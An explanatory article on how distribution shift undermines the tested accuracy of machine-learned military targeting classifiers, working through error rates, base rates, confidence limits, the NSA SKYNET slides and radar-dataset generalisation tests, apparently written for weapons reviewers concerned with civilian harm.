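# Distribution shift and error bounds for learned targeting in weapon systems

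## What learned targeting is and why its tested accuracy may not carry over

A learned targeting classifier is a computer model that labels an object, place or person as a possible military target or not. Developers give the model examples with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts it until most of its answers match those labels, so nobody writes its rule by hand. Armed forces use such models to search more imagery and records than their analysts could review. Before fielding a model, they normally test it on further examples and report an error rate. A weapons reviewer may then have to judge whether that rate will hold elsewhere.

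A classifier's tested accuracy often doesn't carry over to the field, or nobody knows whether it will. Its training examples come from particular places, sensors and months, which make up the training environment. The force then uses it in a field environment with other terrain, vehicles and people. Distribution shift is any difference between the two environments in how probable inputs and labels are. (Machine-learning papers call the training environment the "source" and the field environment the "target", which here doesn't mean a military target.) In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They call the general weakness brittleness, meaning that performance drops fast outside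 the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant.

### Images and records

The older kind of classifier recognises objects in sensor images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the radar branch, which uses synthetic aperture radar. This technique builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and in nearly all weather. The classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993, has three stages. Pre-screening discards the parts of a large scene that clearly hold no target. Discrimination separates real objects from natural clutter in the remaining regions. Classification then identifies each object, sometimes down to the model. An object lost in pre-screening never reaches classification, so an accuracy figure for classification alone leaves out some of the system's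 mistakes. This limitation applies to results on the best-known vehicle collection in the research literature, a US classification set called MSTAR with 14,557 small images of ten vehicle types.

Cameras feed the same kind of classifier. The US programme Project Maven, for example, began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone video.

The other kind scores people or places from records, such as phone data and reports from informants. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, including the Gospel, which lists buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. According to intelligence sources cited in Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from photographs, cellular data, communication patterns and social media connections,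 and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The Israeli military disputes this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the military's statement that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

Image and record classifiers differ most in where their labels come from. Testers can park a known tank in front of a radar, so the label is a physical fact. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is usually an intelligence judgement. If a classifier is trained and tested on such judgements, its test accuracy measures how often it agrees with the analysts. If the analysts were wrong about some group of people, the measured error will not include their mistake.

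Either kind of classifier is one step in a longer process. The classifier scores each case using data from sensors or intercepts, a threshold determines which cases are flagged, and a person or a machine acts on the flag. The Israeli military requires an officer to approve any recommendation from its "big data processing" systems, according to an intelligence official in the NZ Herald. Some weapons can attack without such approval. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and crash into a target, which may switch between human-authorised and automatic attack depending on the mission. They would apply the same oversight to advisory systems, because a system's advice can influence a lethal decision even if the system doesn't carry it out.

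A reviewer needs to know which arrangement applies. A person who checks the classifier's flags can remove a civilian vehicle from the list if they have information the classifier lacked. They cannot correct its omissions, because they see only what it flags.

### What a desert test measures

Some notation helps here. Write x for the input (an image or a record) and y for its correct label, military or civilian. A distribution assigns a probability to every combination of x and y. Call the training environment's distribution P(x, y) and the field environment's Q(x, y). A classifier h makes an error whenever h(x) differs from y, and its error rate in the training environment is

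err(h, P) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P.

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows P. Instead, developers hold out part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. It works because the held-out cases come from P, as the training cases did, but the model has had no chance to memorise them. If the cases are independent draws, the share of errors among them is an unbiased estimate of err(h, P). Developers can spoil the estimate by repeatedly testing on the same held-out cases and keeping whichever version of the model scores best, since they then fit the model to the test as well.

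A hypothetical vehicle classifier is up for review. Its developers tested it in open desert on 1,000 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, none of which had appeared in the training data.

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Civilian vehicles | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The classifier failed to flag 50 of the 1,000 military vehicles, a miss rate of 5%. It flagged 20 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles as military, a false-positive rate of 1%. Overall, it misclassified 70 of the 3,000 vehicles, or 2.3%. A commander now proposes to use it in a wooded town where 1 vehicle in 200 is military.

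Without some further assumption, the 2.3% implies nothing about the classifier's error in the town. No test vehicle stood under a tree, so a classifier that mislabels every half-hidden vehicle could have produced the same table. The reviewer wants err(h, Q), but the test included no samples from Q. Testing another 30,000 vehicles in the desert would estimate err(h, P) more precisely but would not help estimate err(h, Q).

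US test policy partly allows for this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) was still on the *DoW Manuals & Publications* list in July 2026, after the department was renamed the Department of War. The manual defines a system's accuracy as the percentage of correct outputs "over a specific dataset". It separates the test set that developers share with testers, which may come from the same population as the training data, from an independent test set that developers never see. The independent set must represent operations and include some out-of-distribution examples, which are cases unlike the training data. A reviewer therefore needs to know which set produced the 2.3%. If it was the shared set, the figure may apply only to P. The independent set is better evidence, but a few unusual examples added to check robustness are not a sample of the town.

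The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds questions about whether the data cover realistic mission inputs, whether the labels include every category that matters to the mission, and whether categories appear as often and in the same combinations as they would in operations. The desert data clearly fail the last of these, since one vehicle in three is military. The guidebook also notes that no official guidance yet existed on how to comply with the department's rules for checking such data.

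Broad training data would not guarantee that a weapon's tested accuracy carries over to new places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. Its engineers tune it based on the performance they can observe, so it may perform worse in terrain that the training data covered but field tests did not.

### How the town can differ from the desert

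The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored as P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) or as P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y). Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort the kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed, because researchers were using terms inconsistently. One definition of covariate shift they collected has P(y | x) changing, while several others require it to stay fixed. A reviewer who reads "robust to covariate shift" in a vendor's file should therefore ask the vendor for the formula that defines the term.

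Covariate shift usually means that the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not: P(x) differs from Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). In the town, vehicles stand under branches and against walls, so half-hidden shapes that were absent from the desert become common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes, including blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings, heavier fog than the designers planned for, and biased collection of the original data. Zhou and colleagues note that a small change in radar viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the echo, so even the same tank on the same sand may produce an input unlike those in the training data.

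Prior shift means that the share of true military targets changes while each class goes on looking the same: P(y) differs from Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). The desert test set was one-third military, and the town's traffic is 0.5% military. Suppose for a moment that nothing else changed, so that the miss rate stayed at 5% and the false-positive rate at 1%. The overall error is an average of the two, weighted by the mix:

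- desert: 5% × 1/3 + 1% × 2/3 = 2.3%
- town: 5% × 0.005 + 1% × 0.995 = 1.02%

The overall error rate falls by more than half, although the classifier has not improved. It falls because nearly every vehicle is now civilian, and the classifier was already more accurate on civilian vehicles. The overall error rate does not show how many of the flagged vehicles belong to the town's drivers, so it can't establish whether the change is good for them.

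Prior shift also changes the probability that an unclear image shows a military vehicle. Suppose a blurred outline turned out to be military half the time in the desert test. Civilian vehicles outnumbered military ones by two to one there, so a military vehicle must be twice as likely as a civilian one to produce that outline. In the town, the odds that a vehicle is military are 1 to 199 before anyone looks at the image. The outline doubles those odds to 2 to 199, so it is military about 1% of the time. P(y | x) has fallen from 50% to about 1%. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same by definition, so the desert probability would still apply, but under prior shift somebody has to recalculate it.

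The field data cannot show which assumption is right, at least until someone labels some of them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) treats it as impossible, in its setting, to tell the two apart from data alone. The choice then has to rest on an argument about how the data arise. Moreno-Torres and colleagues base it on the direction of cause. A disease produces symptoms, so diagnosis is open to prior shift, while a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there was fraud, so fraud detection is open to covariate shift. A vehicle's type produces its image, so image classifiers are open to prior shift, like diagnosis. Taken strictly, their scheme would rule out covariate shift for images and classify the trees as concept shift, but Hodge and colleagues drop that restriction and use "covariate shift" for images too. Record classifiers are harder to place. Membership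 of an armed group may produce a pattern of calls, or the force may have a rule that makes certain conduct the reason for treating someone as a target, in which case the conduct determines the class.

Concept shift means that the correct label for the same input changes. When a barracks becomes a school, for example, its roof and yard look the same from above. In the town, a relief agency might have bought a dozen army lorries and not repainted them. More images of lorries would not help, because the change doesn't show in them. The reviewer would need someone who knows who owns the lorries. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest type of shift that researchers had tackled.

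The classifier may also be given classes of object that were absent from training, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift. For example, the town has a fire engine with a turntable ladder, a vehicle not found in the desert. A classifier with only two answers must give it one of them, and the desert table can't be used to predict which. The reason the example was missing affects where the fault lies. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the developers claim safety, from inputs inside it that were too rare in the training data. If the developers claimed safety only in open desert, the missing fire engine is not a defect in their work, and the fault would lie with the proposal to move the classifier.

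An opponent may also cause any of these changes deliberately. The Department of Defense guidebook lists adversary responses among the reasons a fielded model's performance drifts.

The town combines all of these shifts. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such mixtures aside as rarer than the pure cases and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Since 2012 researchers have found ways to handle some mixtures under extra assumptions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* discusses a family of shifts that includes covariate shift and prior shift as special cases, and *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) lets a new class appear while the shares of the known classes also change. The second method still requires the known classes to look the same in both environments, but the trees change how they look. Mixtures are probably also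 the norm when a classifier moves to another theatre of war. Anyone who offers a guarantee against one kind of shift should therefore give the reviewer a reason to think that the others are small.

### The questions for the review

The reviewer of the desert classifier has these questions to answer, and the order matters because the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. Which error does the claim limit, over which vehicles, and did the desert test include enough of them to support it?
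2. How much accuracy have comparable classifiers lost when conditions changed in ways like these?
3. What can images of the town, without labels, establish about the error there, and under which assumptions?
4. Which vehicles should the classifier refuse to label, and how reliably can it pick them out?
5. If several descriptions of the town remain plausible, what follows from the worst of them?
6. What can records of earlier targeting decisions add, given that they cover only the decisions somebody actually took?
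7. Where civilians have died after a mistaken identification, which assumption failed, and does the present proposal make it too?
8. Under what conditions may the commander use the classifier in the town, and who checks that those conditions still hold?

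## Stating the error claim and testing it under known conditions

Suppose the developers of the desert classifier report that it is 97.7% accurate. The figure is true but of little use to a reviewer, because a missed tank and a flagged family car lower it by the same amount. It also changes with the mix of vehicles, as the town's lower overall error showed. In the town, where 1 vehicle in 200 is military, a device that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate, better than the classifier.

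A higher figure doesn't remove the ambiguity. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* rejects the assurance that a system is right 99.9% of the time if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. The same accuracy can also produce different results. If 100 of the town's 20,000 vehicles are military, a system that is right 99.9% of the time makes 20 mistakes. If all 20 are missed military vehicles, it flags 80 vehicles, all of them military. If all 20 are civilian vehicles flagged as military, it flags 120, and one in six is civilian.

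### Three rates and their denominators

Two more useful numbers are familiar from the desert table: the false-positive rate, f = P(flagged | civilian) = 1%, and the miss rate, m = P(not flagged | military) = 5%. The same table yields a third, the civilian share of flags:

c = P(civilian | flagged) = 20/970 = 2.1%

For a driver in the town, the risk is f, the chance that the classifier flags a given civilian vehicle. A commander looking at a flag needs to know c, the chance that the flag is wrong. Vendors' files often report the complements instead: specificity is 1 − f, sensitivity or recall is 1 − m, and precision or positive predictive value is 1 − c.

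Writers easily confuse f and c. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, first defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a system classifies non-targets as targets, which is f. Wolf later supposes that people who show every feature the system looks for are targets with 99% probability, and gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100, which is c. Confusing the two would matter little in the desert, where f is 1% and c is 2%, but a great deal in the town, where f is 1% and c is 68%. Any quoted error rate, including the 10% reported for Lavender, therefore needs a stated denominator, such as all non-targets or everyone the system classifies as a target.

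The error claim should also state the threshold used. In Wolf's example, only half of the true targets show every feature, so a strict threshold that requires all of them misses the other half. A looser threshold finds more targets but also flags more civilians. A file that quotes f at a strict threshold and m at a loose one therefore combines figures that the system can't achieve at any single threshold.

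### The civilian share in the town

Let π be the share of all vehicles that are military. A fraction f(1 − π) of all vehicles are civilian and flagged, and a fraction (1 − m)π are military and flagged. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives Bayes' rule for this problem:

c = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + (1 − m)π]

| | Desert test | Town, same error rates | Town, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
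| Military vehicles flagged | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 20 | 199 | 995 |
| Civilian share of flags | 2.1% | 68% | 91% |

The middle column shows the effect of prior shift alone. The classifier's error rates are the same as in the desert, but two in three flags are now wrong because civilians outnumber military vehicles by 199 to 1. The last column also assumes that trees and walls raise the false-positive rate to 5%, which is a guess because nobody has measured it.

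The same rule is easier to carry around in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged vehicle is military = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − m)/f]

The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is 0.95/0.01 = 95 here, so a flag multiplies the odds by 95, from 1:2 to 95:2 in the desert and from 1:199 to 95:199 in the town. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Its likelihood ratio for violent offences is 4.3. Where 17.3% of defendants go on to reoffend violently, 47% of the tool's flags are correct, but only 8% would be correct at a rate of 2%, which is within the usual range before trial.

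People often misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct, even when their job depends on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but physicians often put the figure at 80%. A commander who hears "1% false positives" may well take it to mean that 99% of flags are right.

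A reviewer can also run the formula backwards. To keep the civilian share of flags at or below c, the false-positive rate must satisfy

f ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × (1 − m)π/(1 − π)

For c = 10% in the town this gives f ≤ 0.053%, or about one civilian vehicle in 1,900. The desert test measured a rate nineteen times as high. (The arithmetic can't decide whether 10% is acceptable, and the law's rule on doubt doesn't name a percentage.)

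π is uncertain because nobody has counted the town's military vehicles. If 1 in 100 vehicles were military, 51% of flags would be on civilian vehicles, and if 1 in 500 were, 84% would be. An honest error claim includes a range for π and the civilian share of flags at each end.

These figures describe the classifier's flags before anyone checks them. Wolf uses "detection rate" for the share of false positives that the human operator catches. With a detection rate of 80%, and supposing that the operator wrongly rejects no military vehicles, about 40 of the 199 flagged civilians would remain alongside the 95 military vehicles, so 30% of the approved flags would still be civilian. The detection rate has to be measured on the mix of cases the operator will face. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in experiments that people missed more true cases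 and raised fewer false alarms as true cases became rarer. Pooling several people's judgements generally reduced both kinds of error, but not where the average person was already wrong more than half the time. An operator who practised on desert flags, 98% of which are military, may behave differently on the town's flags, of which only 32% are military. If the experimental pattern holds, the operator would be less likely to approve a civilian flag in the town but more likely to reject a military one, though labelling experiments are quite different from work in a targeting cell.

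### How many vehicles the test needs

The 1% false-positive rate is an estimate from 2,000 vehicles, and another 2,000 from the same desert would give a slightly different figure. An upper confidence limit accounts for this variation. A 95% upper limit comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, gives a number at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

*COIN* (2025), a paper on when language models should decline to answer, sets out two such methods. The first is the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson limit. If the classifier flagged k of n civilian vehicles, the limit is the rate f′ at which a result as good as this one, k or fewer flags, would have only a 5% chance:

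Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) f′^i (1 − f′)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i vehicles out of n. The limit is about 1.45% for 20 flags among 2,000 civilian vehicles, and the same method gives about 6.3% for 50 misses among 1,000 military vehicles. Each limit may fail 5% of the time, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%. Using both limits raises the calculated civilian share of flags in the town from 68% to about 75%, still assuming that only the mix of vehicles differs in the town.

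If the classifier flags no civilians at all, the sum has one term, (1 − f′)^n = 0.05, and the limit is close to 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this bound, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a rate of 1% requires 299 trials. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the classifier flags one civilian, the test needs 473 vehicles to support a rate of 1%. The testers should fix the number of vehicles in advance, because a team that keeps adding vehicles until the limit looks good enough has more chances to get a good result by luck.

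The other method uses Hoeffding's inequality. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives it for a fixed classifier tested on n independent cases:

upper limit = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure, here 0.05. The added margin for 2,000 vehicles is 2.7 percentage points, so the limit is 3.7%. The formula is simple and also works for graded scores between 0 and 1, but it ignores the fact that rare events vary less than common ones. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calls it extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, which is where any tolerable false-positive rate will be.

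| False-positive rate to support | Civilian vehicles needed, none flagged: exact | The same by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.053% (10% civilian share in the town) | about 5,650 | about 5.3 million |

Hoeffding's limit can occasionally be tighter than the exact limit. In simulations for *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), this happened less than 25% of the time even in the worst setting, and the exact limit was tighter on average in every setting. A reviewer who finds Hoeffding's formula in a vendor's file can ask for the exact limit instead, which a computer can calculate almost instantly.

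The bottom row of the table requires a lot of testing but is possible. For much rarer errors, passive testing stops being informative. Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two hypotheses, a worrying error rate and half that rate. If the classifier flags none of 2,000 civilian vehicles, the odds that its error rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall to 37% of what they were. The odds that it is 0.01% rather than 0.005% fall only to 90% of what they were, so the result is almost no help in choosing between those two rates. Kaur, who writes about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models, suggests choosing tests that a bad system would usually fail and a good one would usually pass. If a bad system would fail a test 90% of the time and a good one 10%, a single pass provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean ordinary trials at the 0.1% level. For the vehicle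 classifier, such a test might mean parking civilian lorries where they look most like army ones. This can expose a weakness in few trials, but the failure rate doesn't estimate how often the classifier would flag ordinary traffic.

### Ways to spoil the count

Both methods treat each vehicle as an independent draw from the same conditions, but the vehicles in test collections often aren't independent draws. Suppose the 2,000 civilian images show only 40 vehicles, each filmed 50 times as a drone circled it, and the classifier flags none of them. Applying the rule of three to the images gives an upper limit of 0.15%. But the classifier tends to get 50 nearly identical images of one van all right or all wrong. If it always does, the test has only 40 independent trials and the limit is about 7%. The correct limit is somewhere between the two, depending on how alike the images are. The reviewer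 should ask for the number of distinct vehicles, days and places, and should check that no vehicle appears in both the training and test data.

Error rates can also differ between conditions. Suppose the testers filmed 100 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles at dusk, and 15 of the 20 false flags came from those 100. The rate is then 15% at dusk, with an upper limit of about 22%, and 0.26% at other times. The overall 1% applies only where one vehicle in twenty passes at dusk. If one in five passed at dusk in the town, the false-positive rate would be 3.2% and the civilian share of flags 87%. Error rates can differ between groups of people in the same way. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* reports that COMPAS wrongly flagged 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants as likely to reoffend violently, so no single figure described the risk for both. Testers need a separate count to set an upper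 limit for each condition or group, and 30 vehicles are too few to establish a low one.

Conditions can also differ between the classes. If the testers filmed every military vehicle on a firing range and every civilian one on a road, the classifier may have learned to tell ranges from roads, and it would still do very well on the test.

Tuning can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% has only a 3 or 4% chance of flagging 20 or fewer of 2,000 civilians. But if the developers try 100 such versions, with different thresholds and settings, and the versions' mistakes are independent, at least one will almost certainly do that well, and they will submit that one. *Ensemble Validation* (2016) gives the standard correction, the union bound: the chance that any of 100 limits fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each limit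 is allowed a 0.05% chance of failing instead of 5%. The exact limit for 20 flags in 2,000 then rises from 1.45% to about 2.0%. This correction works only if the developers disclose all 100 versions, and it is simpler to test the final version on a fresh test set.

If the developers decide beforehand to set the threshold where exactly 20 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles exceed it, and no two scores tie, this tuning leaves the exact limit for the false-positive rate valid. The limit may no longer hold if they choose how many false flags, or which version, to report after seeing the results.

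Testing on the training data is the extreme case. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* notes that the fixed-classifier formula doesn't automatically cover this case, and gives a bound that holds for every linear classifier at once. For a linear classifier using ten measurements and 3,000 cases, that bound adds 48 percentage points to the observed error, so independent test data are worth the effort.

### Scores that look like probabilities

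Operators may see a number beside each flag, such as "military, 0.98". This model output may not be the real chance that the vehicle is military, because training can push it towards 0 or 1 without making the model right more often. Testers have to check whether about 98% of the vehicles given that score are military.

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes a way to bound a model's accuracy at different confidence levels. The testers sort held-out cases into K groups by confidence score, count how often the model was right in each group, and compute an exact binomial interval for each count. For all the intervals to hold at once with 95% probability, they allow each a 5%/K chance of failing. Suppose there are ten groups, and the top one contains 400 vehicles the model labelled military, of which 392 are. The observed accuracy is 98%, but the interval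 extends down to about 95%. Groups with fewer vehicles get wider intervals because the testers have less evidence about them.

Even a score that passes this check in the desert is wrong in the town, for the same reason that the blurred outline meant less there. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 in the desert. The prior odds are 99.5 times lower in the town, so the same score means odds of about 0.49 to 1 there, or a probability of 33%. This correction assumes pure prior shift. If the trees have also changed how vehicles look, the score of 0.98 may not correspond to any measured probability.

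### SKYNET

Base rates matter more when a classifier scores a whole population. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and calls made, and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The average innocent person therefore has only five matches, but because any 15 of the 1,000 are enough, the system would still flag 0.0226% of innocent people, or about 226 per million. Doubling the number of attributes without changing the threshold would raise this to about 8%. Real classifiers weigh attributes rather than count them, and their attributes are correlated, so these figures are more an illustration of scale than a forecast.

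Figures from a real programme of this kind are available in NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of US National Security Agency slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The slides describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers using movement and call records from mobile phones in Pakistan. The analysts had seven known courier phones (strictly, seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM identity). They held out each phone in turn, trained a model on the rest, and checked whether it could find the held-out phone. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target.

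A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a false-alarm rate of 0.18% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%. They ran their classifiers on about 55 million phone identifiers.

Critics made the same argument as in the town example. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) both multiplied 0.18% by 55 million to get about 99,000 false alarms. The multiplication is right, although Nextgov wrote of people, while the figure in the slides is for phone identifiers, and one person may have several. The lower rate gives 4,400 false alarms. Because the model misses half of the courier phones, the data would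 have to contain 8,800 of them for even half of the flags to be correct at that rate. Nobody outside the agency knows how many courier phones there were, so outsiders can't compute the share of flags that were wrong.

The leaked error rates are less reliable than they look. The false-alarm rate of 0.008% is 8 phones in 100,000, with an exact upper limit of 0.014%, or about 7,900 phones among 55 million. The miss rate is based on only seven couriers. If the model had missed three of them, the exact 95% interval would run from 10% to 82%. It is also unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 random phones in the test had been used to train the model. If they had, the false-alarm rates are probably too low. Selecting the extra courier phones by their travel patterns may also have made the task easier for a model that uses travel patterns.

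In initial experiments described in the slides, the analysts' first, simpler detector had equal miss and false-alarm rates of 10–20%. It did "much worse" when they compared couriers with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Afghanistan and Pakistan. The false-alarm rate depended on which phones the analysts used to represent innocent people.

The 99,000 figure applies only if the agency treated every phone above the test threshold as a hit, but the slides show analysts looking at the top of a ranked list. Of the 500 phones that the improved model scored highest, 21 were already under surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and called the findings preliminary. The ranking clearly picked up some signal, but a phone under surveillance need not belong to a courier, and the other 479 phones had no label,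 so the list doesn't give an error rate either.

The top-scoring phone among those that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. According to The Intercept, he seems to have been on a US watch list already. A reporter who meets militants has travel and calling patterns somewhat like a courier's, and a test that treats the watch list as truth would count his high score as a correct detection.

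SKYNET's role in drone strikes, if any, is unknown. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing this programme. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes such tools as more likely to have been one of several sources for human analysts and commanders. Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government might kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), the judge dismissed his claim, calling the step from SKYNET's list to the government's "mere speculation" and noting that he had not alleged a strike on anyone SKYNET had listed. The judge ruled on the pleadings, and the court heard no evidence about how the agencies used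 the scores.

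## Measuring how much accuracy is lost in unfamiliar conditions

The error limits calculated for the desert classifier apply only to more vehicles from the same desert. Its developers could have learned something about other places by training the model on data from some desert sites and testing it on a site it had never seen. The gap between that score and the ordinary test score measures how much accuracy is lost when the site changes. A reviewer can't use this gap to determine the error in the town, but can use it to learn which changes usually cause little loss of accuracy in this kind of classifier.

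### Leaving out a whole condition

Splitting a collection randomly into training and test sets makes the test too easy when the collection contains many near-copies, such as successive video frames of one vehicle. *YOLOatr* (2025) uses infrared footage of this kind from the US Department of Defense. It runs one test with training and test images from the same distances, and another with training images from short range and test images from long range.

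To measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new place, developers remove every image of one place from the training data, train the model, and count the misses and false flags on the removed images. They compare the result with a matched test, where training and test images come from the same places. Both tests should use the same number of training images, because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself. The developers can then put the images back and repeat the process for any other condition that somebody recorded, such as an angle, a sensor or a type of vehicle. If they change two conditions at once, they can't tell which one lowered accuracy.

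The force will normally use a different model from the one in such a test, because the final model is trained on all the data. This matters because separately trained models can perform very differently in unfamiliar conditions. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained one network 50 times on simulated radar images of ten vehicles, from different random starting weights. On real images taken from about the same angle, the 50 versions scored between 70% and 87%. On real images from a steeper angle, they scored between 10.5% and 95.6%. The steep test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the highest and lowest scores are imprecise. But two versions that had scored 81% and 82% on the real images used for validation scored 68% and 45% in the steep test. The final model and every retrained version therefore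 need their own tests at the new angle.

### Some changes cost far more than others

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a large radar collection built for tests of this kind at China's National University of Defense Technology. A radar on a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. It used two radar bands, four polarisations (the orientations of the radio waves sent and received) and depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the collection has about 97,000 distinct images.

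Liu and colleagues compared ten classification models. One of them, SARATR-X, had first learned general features from about 180,000 other radar images. The scores below are the percentage of vehicles each model classified correctly. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| What differs between training and test | Training images | SARATR-X | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
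| Radar band | 27,711 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 24,361 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° to steeper) | 24,361 | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 18,636 | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 19,584 | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The polarisation and depression-angle tests give the fairest comparison because their training sets are the same size, as are their test sets. SARATR-X scored 45 points lower when the angle changed. A vendor's demonstration that a classifier remains accurate in a new radar band is very weak evidence that it will remain accurate at a new viewing angle.

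The scene test has a smaller training set than the matched one, but this explains little of the loss. In a second matched test, with 50 vehicle types and only 18,071 training images, SARATR-X still scored 85.2%. A difference in the spacing of viewing angles doesn't seem to be the cause either. The drone photographed vehicles every 5° around the circle in the city, but only every 30° in the open-ground scenes used for training. In the factory the spacing was 30°, as in training, and SARATR-X scored 18.4% there, compared with 20.4% in the city.

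The matched score was also a poor guide to which model to choose. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it, came fifth in the matched test with 89.1% but first in the new scenes with 33.6%. In woodland it scored 27.6%, compared with 2.7% for SARATR-X.

These percentages aren't false-positive rates. Every vehicle in the collection is civilian, and many of the errors will be one make of car mistaken for another, which endangers nobody. The 50-type test adds the ten military vehicles of MSTAR, the older US collection, but it would be a poor test of telling military vehicles from civilian ones, because all its military images come from a 1990s American radar flown mostly over one grass field and all its civilian images come from the Chinese drone. A network could separate the two groups perfectly by recognising which radar took each image.

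### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Shaya tested whether the networks lost accuracy in new scenes because they had partly learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle. Shaya trained ConvNeXt, a general image network, separately on four kinds of input: the full image, the image with a blank square over the vehicle, the image with everything outside that square blanked, and the position of the square alone. The last input tested whether the vehicle's type could be predicted from its place in the picture.

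| What the network sees | Random split, all scenes | Trained on open ground, tested in the same scenes | Trained on open ground, tested in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
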